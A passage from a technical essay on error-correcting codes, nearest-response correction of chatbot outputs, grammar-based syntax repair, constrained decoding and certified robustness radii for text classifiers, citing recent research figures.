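The remedy is to ignore distances between responses that have the same meaning. Responses with the same meaning form a class, and δ is the smallest distance between two responses in different classes. If the output is less than δ/2 from some member of the right class, the nearest approved response belongs to that class. The earlier proof still works if one compares that member only with responses from other classes. The user may get a different wording from the intended one, but the meaning will be right.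 In the list of five, δ is 6, so the layer can again correct two word errors.

Coding theorists have studied this arrangement. *Function-Correcting Codes* (Lenz, Bitar and colleagues, 2021) considers a receiver who needs only some function of the message, such as the result of a calculation on stored data. Codewords must be at least 2t + 1 apart if their messages give different values of the function, but may be closer if the values agree. *Function-Correcting Partition Codes* (Rajput, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from any division of the messages into blocks, and requires a distance of at least 2t + 1 only between codewords for messages in different blocks. If the blocks are meaning classes, this is the condition δ ≥ 2t + 1.

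A code can also have two minimum distances, one between any two codewords and a larger one between codewords with different function values. *Non-Existence of Some Function-Correcting Codes With Data Protection* (2026) studies such codes. Applied to approved responses, a code of this kind would let the layer restore the exact wording after a few errors and at least the meaning after more. Lenz and colleagues allow a separate minimum for each pair of codewords, so an operator could require the largest distances between the answers that are most dangerous to confuse.

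Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, also group synonymous codewords, but they measure distance differently. Their decoder multiplies the probabilities of the received word under every codeword in a group and chooses the group with the largest product. When they pair the sixteen codewords of a (7,4) Hamming code, the minimum distance between groups is 2 by their formula, although δ for the same pairs is 3.

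Their rule would be risky for approved responses. If each symbol is equally likely to go wrong, multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the distances, and the rule picks the answer with the smaller total. Suppose an output exactly matches one of two approved wordings of the right answer and is 10 edits from the other, while both wordings of a wrong answer are 4 edits away. The distances total 10 for the right answer and 8 for the wrong one, so the rule picks the wrong answer despite the exact match. Returning the single nearest response avoids this.

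Meaning classes solve the problem caused by paraphrases, but not the one caused by the ibuprofen pair. "You can" and "you cannot" belong to different classes, so δ is still 1 for the full list. Adding a paraphrase can also lower δ, because one wording of "yes" that is close to one wording of "no" is enough to make δ small. If the classes contained every way of saying "yes" and every way of saying "no", δ would almost always be 1.

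Instead of a list, an operator might prefer a continuous permitted region, such as all embeddings within a certain angle of a reference vector. Such a region contains points that are arbitrarily close together, so its minimum distance is 0 and there is no radius within which decoding restores the original point. Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere, and *A Quantum Analog of Delsarte's Linear Programming Bounds* notes that any set of points on a sphere with a positive minimum distance must be finite. Projecting an embedding into the permitted region may still be useful, but it ensures only that the result lies in the region.

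### Enough room for separated responses

The space of possible texts has plenty of room for responses that are far apart. Take texts of 20 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, such texts. In Hamming distance, a ball of radius 3 contains

V = 1 + 20 × 99,999 + 190 × 99,999² + 1,140 × 99,999³ ≈ 1.14 × 10¹⁸

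texts. The sphere-packing bound therefore allows up to about 8.8 × 10⁸¹ responses with a correction radius of 3.

That figure is only an upper limit, but we can build an enormous set by choosing any text, crossing out every text within distance 6 of it, choosing another from those that remain, and repeating. Any two chosen texts are then at least 7 apart, as a correction radius of 3 requires. Each choice removes at most about 3.9 × 10³⁴ texts, so we can choose more than 2 × 10⁶⁵ before none remain. Lenz and colleagues use this argument, known as the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, for binary codes with a separate minimum distance for each pair of codewords, but the counting works for any alphabet. Under edit distance each choice removes more texts, but a rough count still leaves room for more than 10⁵⁹ responses.

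Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, which doesn't matter to a code designer because codewords don't have to mean anything. The problem in *Three Improved Lower Bounds for Binary Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) is to find as many binary words as possible with a given length and minimum distance. For example, 00000, 00111, 11001 and 11110 have a minimum distance of 3. The designer can choose words purely for their separation, but a pharmacist chooses responses because they are true, clear and useful, and a clear way to contradict a sentence is often to change one word of it.

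### Rewording opposed answers

The operator could still add a second requirement, that approved answers be far enough apart, and reword any that are too close. The radio spelling alphabet does something similar for letters. "B" and "D" are easy to confuse on a bad line, so it replaces them with "Bravo" and "Delta".

The pharmacy could replace "You cannot take ibuprofen with this medicine" with "Avoid ibuprofen until your treatment ends", which is seven edits from "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine". It could also change the double-dose answer to "Swallow two tablets at breakfast and two at dinner", which is nine edits from the single-dose answer. All six answers would then be at least six edits apart, so the layer could correct up to two word errors, or detect up to five if it doesn't also try to correct them.

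The spelling alphabet works because the person speaking says "Bravo". The model has learned ordinary English, so it might write "You cannot take ibuprofen with this medicine", which is correct advice but no longer on the list. That sentence is seven edits from "Avoid ibuprofen until your treatment ends" and one edit from "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine", so the layer would replace the warning with its opposite. A decoder that abstains on distant outputs would not abstain here, because one edit is well within the correction radius.

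The operator could put the old wording back as a second member of the "no" class, but that would return δ to 1. Rewording therefore helps only if the model writes the approved sentences with at most a few stray symbols. There is little reason to protect against stray symbols, because software normally passes a model's tokens to the correction layer unchanged. The errors that matter occur while the model is producing the answer, and they can change more than two words.

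Another design keeps the wording of the approved responses and adds a tag to each. Lenz and colleagues show that if only a yes-or-no value needs protection, 2t extra binary digits are enough to correct t errors, and no code of this kind can use fewer. For t = 2, the operator could attach "yes yes yes yes" to one ibuprofen answer and "no no no no" to the other, which puts them five edits apart. If the sentence and the tag then disagree, the layer returns the answer that matches the tag. For example, the output "You cannot take ibuprofen with this medicine yes yes yes yes" is one edit from the approved response tagged "yes" and four from the one tagged "no", so the layer returns "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine".

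If the tag determines which response is sent, the model may as well write only a code for the response it selects, which the layer then looks up. This solves the problem of closeness completely, because the operator can choose the codes purely for separation, as a code designer would, and keep the medical wording as clear as possible. Whether the layer sends the right answer still depends on the second premise, that the sender transmitted the codeword the receiver should recover.

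### Errors made before encoding

An error-correcting code restores the message that was sent, even if that message was wrong. If a nurse looks up the wrong patient and radios the wrong blood group, the code will accurately deliver the wrong blood group. Suppose the right response is a, but the model selects another approved response b and writes it with e symbol errors, where e is less than d/2 and d is the minimum distance between approved responses. The layer returns b. The model's output is at least d − e away from a, which is more than d/2 and therefore too far for the layer to recover a. Increasing the minimum distance only moves the output farther from a.

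There is some evidence that language models settle on an answer, including a wrong one, before they write it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to a continuation with "yes" and to one with "no". They counted the preference as settled once it favoured the eventual answer with a confidence of about 88% or more and did not flip again.

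On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer became readable in the text. When comparing two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time. In eight of the wrong cases, it had settled on its wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before that answer became readable. Zhang and colleagues point out that their measure tracks what the model will say rather than what is true, and that it does not measure belief in general.

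Signs of a coming mistake may appear even earlier. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they read a question but before they wrote anything. A linear classifier trained on these activations could predict whether the answer would be correct, although it did worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they write their reasoning.

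*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such readings. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in its conclusion, a classifier did no better than chance at reading that answer from the model's internal state. One token before, the classifier scored 0.857. It may have been detecting the word the model was about to write rather than a decision the model had already made.

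Sometimes there may be no earlier decision. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model is supposed to think of a secret number. If every run is identical until the model has to reveal the number, and software picks tokens at random only at that point, any difference between the revealed numbers must come from the random choice, and no run had its own number before then. For a correction layer, this would mean that the model had not "sent" any particular response until chance selected one. If chance selects a wrong response and the model writes it out without further errors, the layer has no trace of the right one to work from.

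Assigning codewords to the responses doesn't avoid this problem. Dietterich and Bakiri did improve automatic classification with codes, and their method shows what would have to be different. To classify handwritten digits, they give each of the ten classes a codeword of 15 binary digits. They train a separate classifier for each position, and each classifier answers a different yes-or-no question about the image. The 15 answers form a received word, and the system chooses the class with the nearest codeword. Because any two codewords differ in at least 7 positions, up to three classifiers can be wrong without changing the result.

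Codes of this kind gave statistically significant improvements on six of eight data sets when the classifiers were decision trees, and on three of the five tried with neural networks. In an English pronunciation task, decision trees with a 61-digit code got between 73.3% and 73.8% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for a single tree choosing among all the classes directly. Changing which codeword was assigned to which class made no significant difference. But Dietterich and Bakiri stress that the method works only if errors in different positions are relatively uncorrelated, because when many classifiers go wrong together, the received word ends up too far from the right codeword to be corrected.

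One misreading of the user's question can make many digits of a 15-digit response code wrong, because a language model doesn't judge the question separately for each digit. If it mistakes a question about a double dose for one about a single dose, it can accurately write the code for the single-dose response, which differs from the correct code in at least seven digits.

The operator could come closer to the original method by asking the model 15 separate yes-or-no questions about the user's message, one for each digit. How much this would help depends on how correlated the errors in the answers are. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each classifier's estimate and analyse mathematically how much more often the combined system errs than an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities.

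If the noise is independent between classifiers, a large enough minimum distance makes this excess error as small as one likes. If the same noise shifts all the classifiers equally, it cancels out when the decoder compares codewords, at least for codes in which every codeword has the same number of 1s. Noise attached to a category is more harmful, as it affects every classifier that has this category on its "yes" side. A model that misreads one drug name as another would make roughly this kind of error, since the misreading would affect its answers to many of the questions.

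For codes in which all codewords are equally far apart and have the same number of 1s, Kumoi and colleagues give the effective distance as

d_eff = d / (σ₀² + σ_c² d/2),

where σ₀² is the variance of the independent noise and σ_c² that of the category noise. With σ₀² = 0.6 and σ_c² = 0.2, a Hamming distance of 6 has an effective distance of 5. Raising the Hamming distance to 24 gives 8, raising it to 100 gives about 9.4, and no code can exceed 10. They prove that a similar ceiling, 2/σ_c², applies to every table of codewords, so some excess error always remains however long the code and however far apart its codewords.

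## Correcting text to the nearest valid string

Nearest-codeword decoding should suit computer programs better than medical advice. A grammar defines exactly which programs are valid, and many of the mistakes that stop a program from running are symbol errors, such as a missing bracket or an extra comma. A parser, which checks a program against the grammar, already detects these errors. Correcting them means finding the valid string the programmer meant to type.

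In 1972 Alfred Aho and Thomas Peterson published a parser that finds a nearest valid string in edit distance. It works for any context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid strings out of smaller parts. The rules for balanced brackets, for example, are

S →, S → (S), S → SS,

where S stands for any valid string. A pair of brackets is valid, and so are a valid string inside a pair of brackets and two valid strings in a row. Aho and Peterson add rules for a wrong, missing or extra symbol, so that the enlarged grammar accepts every string. The parser then looks for the way of building the input that uses the fewest added rules. Undoing the errors that those rules stand for gives a nearest valid string. The grammar takes the place of the list of codewords, which would be infinite.

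### Listing the valid strings in a ball

Several valid strings may be equally near the broken string. In *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection*, Considine (2025) therefore lists the valid strings within a chosen edit distance and ranks them with language models.

The method first builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings in the ball. An automaton is a network of states connected by arrows, and reading a string means following the arrows from state to state. Each state here records a position in the broken string and the number of edits made so far. Three symbols and at most one edit require only eight states. The string(), for instance, takes this path:

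| Symbol read | Edit | Position in) | Edits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | none | 1 | 0 |
| ) | none | 2 | 0 |
| ( | insertion | 2 | 1 |
| ) | none | 3 | 1 |

The next step is to intersect the automaton with the grammar, which means keeping only the paths that spell valid strings. An ordinary parser works out which stretches of a string are valid, starting with the shortest. Considine's method does the same for stretches of a path. The first two rows of the table spell a valid string, and so do the last two. The rule S → SS joins these strings, so the whole path also spells a valid string. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and colleagues proved in 1961 that such an intersection always has a context-free grammar.

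The ball around) contains eleven strings, and three of them are valid:

| Repair | Edit |
|---|---|
| | Delete a closing bracket |
| (()) | Insert an opening bracket at the start |
|() | Insert an opening bracket before the last symbol |

All three are one edit away, so distance can't determine which to choose. A single edit to a balanced string always unbalances it, so this language has a minimum distance of 2, like the parity code. The parser can therefore detect any single error but can't always correct it.

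Hamming distance would allow no repair, because balanced strings have an even length and this one has three symbols. Even among strings of equal length, edit distance gives larger balls than Hamming distance once the radius exceeds 1. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² texts lie within two substitutions of a 50-token text. The edit-distance ball of radius 2 contains all of these and also shifted texts, such as the one in which the first token has moved to the end. Larger balls cover more errors, but they also overlap at a smaller radius.

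### Valid programs that mean different things

Equally near repairs can give different results when the program runs. Suppose somebody types 2 * (3 + 4 * 5 and forgets a bracket. If the grammar allows only numbers, brackets, addition and multiplication, there are four ways to make this valid with one edit:

| Repair | Value |
|---|---|
| 2 * 3 + 4 * 5 | 26 |
| 2 * (3) + 4 * 5 | 26 |
| 2 * (3 + 4) * 5 | 70 |
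| 2 * (3 + 4 * 5) | 46 |

A full programming language protects less against errors than the bracket language because its minimum distance is 1, like that of the pharmacy's six answers. Both a + b and a − b are valid, so a parser can't detect that somebody typed the wrong sign. It can still project any invalid program onto a valid one, but recovering the program the programmer intended requires information about what people usually write.

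### Repairing real Python errors

Considine tested how much such knowledge helps correct errors in Python code. The data paired about 20,500 broken snippets from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, with versions that people had fixed. About 6,800 pairs had fewer than 80 tokens (units of program text such as keywords, brackets or names) and needed at most three edits. Considine used 4,586 of these for training and 2,238 for testing. The method treats all names as one kind of token and all numbers as another, which leaves 88 kinds in total.

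The balls are still very large. A 40-token snippet has about 6.5 billion variants with exactly three tokens substituted, not counting insertions and deletions. The grammar rules out most of these, but the number of valid strings still rises steeply with the number of edits. Considine found that listing all the valid strings was typically feasible only up to one edit beyond the distance to the nearest one, and the method searches that far.

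A fast statistical model, trained on about six million Python snippets, first selects up to 512 likely candidates. A slower neural network then compares each candidate with the broken snippet and ranks them. The test counts a repair as correct only if its tokens match the human fix, so an equally good but different repair counts as a failure.

| Position of the human fix in the ranking | Snippets | Share |
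|---|---|---|
| First | 659 | 29% |
| Second to tenth | 626 | 28% |
| Below tenth | 349 | 16% |
| Outside the searched set | 604 | 27% |

The method always found the human fix when that fix needed one or two edits. The 604 misses were therefore snippets where a person made three edits although one would have produced a valid program. Across all 6,800 snippets, no valid program was closer to the broken snippet than the human fix in about 54% of cases. The human fix was one edit further away than the nearest valid program in another 35%, and two edits further in 11%. A decoder that always returned a nearest valid program could match at most about 54% of the human fixes, even if it broke every tie correctly.

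Considine compared the method with three others. Seq2Parse combines a neural network with an error-correcting parser. Break-It-Fix-It (BIFI) is a neural network trained by breaking working code and repairing it. GPT-5.4 mini, a small general-purpose model, received a short prompt for one repair. The table shows the share of snippets for which each method's first suggestion matched the human fix. Each range runs from the worst to the best result across eight groups of snippets, divided by length.

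| Edits in the human fix | Considine's method | Seq2Parse | BIFI | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27–58% | 21–41% | 18–33% | 40–63% |
| 2 | 35–48% | 10–14% | 11–21% | 4–22% |
| 3 | 11–24% | 2–9% | 2–5% | 3–10% |

For single edits, GPT-5.4 mini did better than Considine's method on all snippets of 20 tokens or more, although it had no grammar. Considine's systematic search helped when the fix needed several edits. Even with 20,000 attempts per snippet, BIFI produced the human fix for only 21% to 52% of two-edit errors, depending on snippet length.

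### Nearest and most probable

The ranking step replaces nearest-codeword decoding with a different rule. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the sender meant c, given that y arrived, is proportional to

P(c) × P(y given c).

The first factor, called the prior, is the probability that the sender would choose c. The second factor falls as distance increases. Nearest-codeword decoding does not use the prior, even though some strings are much more common than others in ordinary writing and in programs.

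Suppose a typist produces "teh", and each additional edit makes a typing error 99 times less likely, as each additional wrong digit does on the channel with a 1% error rate. "Ten" is one edit away, while "the" is two edits away because edit distance counts swapping two adjacent letters as two edits. If the typist writes "the" 500 times as often as "ten", then "the" is still about five times as likely to be the intended word.

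If the prior is accurate, choosing the most probable codeword is right more often than choosing the nearest, but it gives up the guarantee. A nearest-codeword decoder never changes a received word that is already a codeword, whereas a decoder with a prior may. If a company has 200 customers called Johnson for each one called Jonson, and a one-letter slip is 99 times less likely than correct typing, the decoder with a prior will change every correctly typed "Jonson" to "Johnson". It does better on average because it favors common codewords at the expense of rare ones. In the pharmacy's approved set, "Call an ambulance now" would be a rare one, since few customers need to hear it.

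### Language models and noisy messages

Radio engineers have begun to use language models as the prior for messages that a channel code failed to restore. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Short Wins Long*, simulated the transmission of English sentences of 57 to 64 characters. They compared one long code for the whole sentence with several short codes, each protecting part of it. Long codes generally correct errors better, but when one fails, it often garbles the entire sentence, while a failed short code leaves a gap of a few characters in otherwise readable text.

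Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BART to fill such gaps. They tested it on 500 sentences and counted a sentence as wrong if even one character differed from the original. With a fairly weak signal, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 decibel, the shares of wrong sentences were:

| Code | Without the language model | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| One long code | 53.3% | 49.1% |
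| Eight short codes | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| Sixteen short codes | 93.4% | 54.9% |

In one case, the second part of a sentence was garbled, and the receiver got "Everythi", eight meaningless characters and "back to normal in the town". The model correctly restored "Everything went back to normal in the town". Short codes combined with a language model recover more sentences than the long code only when the signal is weak. At 2.5 decibels, the long code alone got about one sentence in 10,000 wrong.

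The context doesn't always determine the missing word. In Hao and colleagues' example, "The patient requires antibiotics", many other words would fit if the last one were lost, and the model may choose a wrong one. They have the receiver request a part again when the model assigned a low probability to the words it filled in. This is a form of abstention, but a wrong word that fits the sentence well may get a high probability, and the receiver would then accept it.

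*CL-SEC* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of errors a language model can make when it corrects text from context alone. It may replace "corrupted" with "encrypted", which reads well but is false, or "messages" with "transmitted signals", which keeps the meaning but not the wording. The paper's method also uses the channel decoder's probabilities that each bit is a 0 or a 1. It scores every dictionary word of the right length by multiplying the probabilities of that word's bits. If no word stands out, a language model estimates how well each one fits the surrounding text, and the method multiplies the two scores.

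"Corrupted" and "encrypted" both have nine letters, so length doesn't distinguish them, but they differ in four positions. Suppose the context makes "encrypted" 6 times as likely as "corrupted", but the received bits are 600 times as likely if the word was "corrupted". Multiplying the probabilities makes "corrupted" 100 times as likely as "encrypted".

Wang and colleagues simulated 50 transmissions of each of 150 articles and emails. At 2 decibels, their method reduced the share of wrong bits from 1.39% to about 0.009% with one common type of code. At 1 decibel, they also tested the parts of the method separately:

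- Choosing the dictionary word that best matched the received bits left 0.463% of the bits wrong.
- Letting the language model alone replace the doubtful words left 0.457% wrong, an improvement of about 1%.
- Multiplying the two scores left about 0.05% wrong, a ninefold improvement.

The improvement was smaller when the simulated signal faded in and out. At 1 decibel, the share of wrong words fell only from 59% to 40%, because the channel provided less evidence to combine with the context.

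In the radio case, the noise was independent of the language model, so the received bits could correct a bad guess. A correction layer for a chatbot lacks this second source of evidence. If the chatbot's own model ranks the possible corrections, the misreading that caused the error is likely to lead to the same wrong answer again.

### Preventing invalid text during generation

Software can stop a model from writing invalid text instead of repairing the text afterward. In constrained decoding, a checker examines each token the model proposes and rejects any that would make a valid text impossible. The model must then choose another token.

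*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TypeScript, a programming language with a checker that verifies whether a program uses each kind of data correctly. Six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters solved short programming tasks with and without the checker. In 22 of 24 combinations of model, task set and randomness setting, significantly more programs passed all their tests without the checker. The best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, solved 82.3% of one set of tasks without the checker and 72.3% with it.

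The checker did harm because it rejected some valid programs. For instance, TypeScript lets a program call a function before defining it, but the checker did not. In one task, a model had written "is" and was about to call a function named isPalindrome that it would define later. The checker blocked this, so the model completed the name as isNaN, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program was valid but did the wrong thing. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it reached the time or length limit.

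Constrained decoding can miss the most probable valid program because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose a model gives a probability of 89% to a program that calls isPalindrome, 1% to one that calls isNaN, and 10% to one that does the test without a separate function. If the checker forbids isPalindrome, the most probable valid program is the one without a separate function. But the model will probably choose "is", since the two names that start with it have a combined probability of 90%, and then isNaN is the only valid option left. Biagiola and colleagues found that, at a low level of randomness, constrained programs were significantly less probable under the model's own distribution than unconstrained ones in about a fifth of the tasks.

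With a complete checker, the method helped or made no difference. For TOML, a simple format for configuration files, the share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for the smallest model and stayed at 62.5% for the largest. Biagiola and colleagues then changed one detail of the grammar, forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The space doesn't affect a file's content, but the largest model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

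An approved set is an extremely incomplete checker, because it rejects almost every sensible sentence. With the pharmacy's reworded list, it can reverse the model's meaning, just as nearest-response correction can. If a model starts to write "You cannot take ibuprofen with this medicine", the software accepts "You" but rejects "cannot". The only approved response that begins with "You" tells the patient that they can take it.

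## Certified radii for text classifiers

A text classifier gives each text one label from a short list, such as "spam" or "not spam". An operator might use one to sort customers' questions by topic or to block unsafe answers. For some classifiers, a text can be given a certified radius, which is a number of edits r such that every text within r edits of it gets the same label. Depending on the method, this guarantee is either proved or holds with high statistical confidence.

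Researchers developed these certificates because small changes to a text can mislead a classifier. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". A language model will probably classify it as positive, but changing the word to "polite" can flip the classification. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

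### Voting over shortened copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among the results. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version for edit distance in which the noise consists of deletions. Applied to words, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting each word of each copy with probability p.
2. Label every copy with an ordinary classifier that has practised on shortened texts.
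3. Return the label with the most votes.
4. Estimate μ, the probability that a random copy gets this label, and calculate the radius from μ and p.

To see where the radius comes from, suppose somebody replaces r words of the text. Pair each copy of the old text with a copy of the new one that has lost the words in the same positions. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r replaced words. The two copies are then identical and get the same label. Even if the label changes in every other pair, the winning label loses at most 1 − pʳ of its probability. Insertions and deletions can't do more damage than replacements, so for every text within r edits, the probability of the winning label is at least

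μ − 1 + pʳ.

The label keeps its majority as long as this is at least one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, suppose that p = 0.9 and that 95% of the copies get the label "spam". The guaranteed share of votes for "spam" then falls with each edit:

| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share | 95% | 85% | 76% | 68% | 61% | 54% | 48% |

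The certified radius is 5. A unanimous vote would raise it only to 6, because the deletion rate limits the radius. At a deletion rate of p = 0.99, a unanimous vote would give a radius of 68, but the classifier would have to label each copy from about one word in a hundred.

Nobody can calculate μ exactly for a text of ordinary length, since a 200-word text has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of deletion. The method therefore estimates μ cautiously from a sample of copies, using a value that μ exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. If that estimate is too low for a majority, the classifier abstains.

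### Deleting more from longer texts

A long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable as praise or complaint. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the deletion rate rise with the number of words, |x|. In their experiments the rate is

ψ(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|),

where p_min is a minimum rate and k is the average number of words that remain in a copy of a longer text. With p_min = 0.9 and k = 23, a 230-word review loses 90% of its words and a 460-word review loses 95%.

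Inserting or deleting words also changes the deletion rate, which complicates the proof. For each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r, the method calculates the lowest probability the winning label could have and the highest the runner-up could have. It increases r until the winning label might lose.

Huang and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, using 1,000 copies of each text for the vote and 4,000 for the radius. They also tried a variant, AdaptDel+, which searches for the best value of k in each range of text lengths. The radii below are averages, measured in words, with wrongly labelled texts counted as 0.

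| Dataset and task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Radius, fixed 90% rate | Radius, AdaptDel | Radius, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, star ratings from 1 to 5 | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
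| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about equally long, but the emails have much larger radii. Raising the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% increased the average radius for the emails from 0.53 to 11.58 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. For IMDB reviews, it increased the average radius from 0.34 to 4.26, but accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%. A likely reason is that spam emails contain signs of spam in many places, while whether a review is positive may depend on a few words.

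### Limiting the effect of each edit

A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. Let g be the margin between the winning label and a rival, and suppose that one edit can change this margin by at most G, called a Lipschitz constant. After r edits the margin is still at least g − rG, so the winner stays ahead as long as r is less than g/G. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, two edits cannot change the label. If there are several rivals, the smallest g/G determines the radius.

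Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate G for a small neural network that reads text character by character. They find a limit for each stage of the network:

- The network first turns each character into a vector. One edit adds, removes or swaps a single vector, so the change is no larger than the longest vector or the greatest distance between two vectors.
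- A convolutional layer then computes each of its outputs from a window of 5 or 10 neighbouring characters. An edited character affects only the windows that contain it, and the layer's weights limit the total effect.
- The last stage adds up the outputs and turns them into scores. The difference between two labels' weights limits how much their margin can change.

Multiplying the limits gives G. The certificate needs only one run of the network. Because it involves no sampling, it is a proof rather than a statistical estimate.

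Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, one network trained this way was 87.2% accurate but had G = 129, and none of its decisions could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of each stage by its limit, which keeps G at 1 or below. With this change, the same kind of network's accuracy fell to 66.6%.

The table shows, for each dataset, the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. An edit here is a single character.

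| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | True value, 1 edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 62.1% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 45.2% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 92.0% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 67.4% |

The last column comes from trying every text one edit away. A single AG-News item can have more than 85,000 such texts. The exhaustive search took 29 seconds per item, while the certificate took about a hundredth of a second. But the certificate is pessimistic, and on IMDB it covers fewer than half of the reviews that no single edit can flip.

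It also doesn't extend to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, because their scores have no such limit G. Smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only a model's answers.

### Certificates for language models and their cost

*CluCERT* applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. It first uses a language model to pick out the most informative words of the input. It then replaces random words with synonyms, discards variants whose meaning has changed, and takes a vote among ChatGPT's answers to the remaining variants. The average certified radius was 1.58 replaced words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang, Jin and colleagues suggest that SST-2 scored low because its sentences are short and depend on a few emotional words.

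It is safer to treat these figures as estimates than as guarantees. They cover only replacements, and they apply to the shortened input, but changing a word in the full text could change which words the first step keeps. The proof also assumes that what fills a gap depends only on the words left in place, whereas a synonym depends on the word it replaces.

Smoothing requires thousands of model runs for every input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose a substitute that needs fewer runs, which they call a proxy certificate. The system adds noise to the input once and approves the decision if the model's score for the label is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred typical inputs and choose a value at which the proxy rarely approves inputs that the full certificate rejects. A full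 certificate typically takes about 2,000 runs per input, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The proxy replaces the 1,950 with one, for a total of 51.

The table shows certified accuracy by radius, in tokens, for the full certificate and the proxy, both tested on AG-News with RoBERTa. The full certificate covers all edits, and the proxy covers only insertions.

| Radius | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
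|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |
| Proxy | 92.0% | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

The operator can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. In a test on images, this achieved the same coverage as the full certificate and took an average of 829 runs.

With the usual setting, the proxy's guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be cases where an attack changes the label and the proxy still approves the input. The limit doesn't apply to any particular input or label, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate may be higher for rare labels, which for the pharmacy would include "Call an ambulance now". The 5% is also a share of all inputs, including those the proxy doesn't approve. At radius 5 the proxy approved only 4.5% of the texts, so the limit would hold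 even if every approval were wrong.

### Certified radius and correction radius

A certificate can show that tampering did not change a classifier's decision. If somebody makes up to two edits to a customer's message and the altered message has a certified radius of 2, the original lies within that radius because edit distance is symmetric. The classifier would therefore have given the original the same label. This resembles decoding, except that the system recovers only the label, not the text.

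A correction layer has to repair an output, whereas the certificate covers edits to an input. The output may be wrong even when the user's question arrived intact, in which case there are no edits for the certificate to cover.

Unlike the correction radius t, which holds for every codeword, a certified radius has to be calculated separately for each text. If the classifier uses more than one label, some texts must have a certified radius of 0. We can turn any spam email into a harmless one by changing one word at a time, and the label has to switch at some step. The texts just before and after the switch are one edit apart and have different labels, so both have a radius of 0.

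A nearest-codeword decoder also returns the right codeword if there are at most t errors, while a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same. A program that labels every text "positive" therefore has an unlimited certified radius. Abad Rocamora and colleagues came close to producing one when they tried to keep G small by penalising large values during training. With the heaviest penalty, one network labelled 56.2% of SST-2 sentences correctly and had a certified accuracy of 55.7%, which is about the score for always giving the same label. Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, but measuring it requires known labels, which are available for test data but not when the classifier is in use.

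### When the right label changes inside the ball

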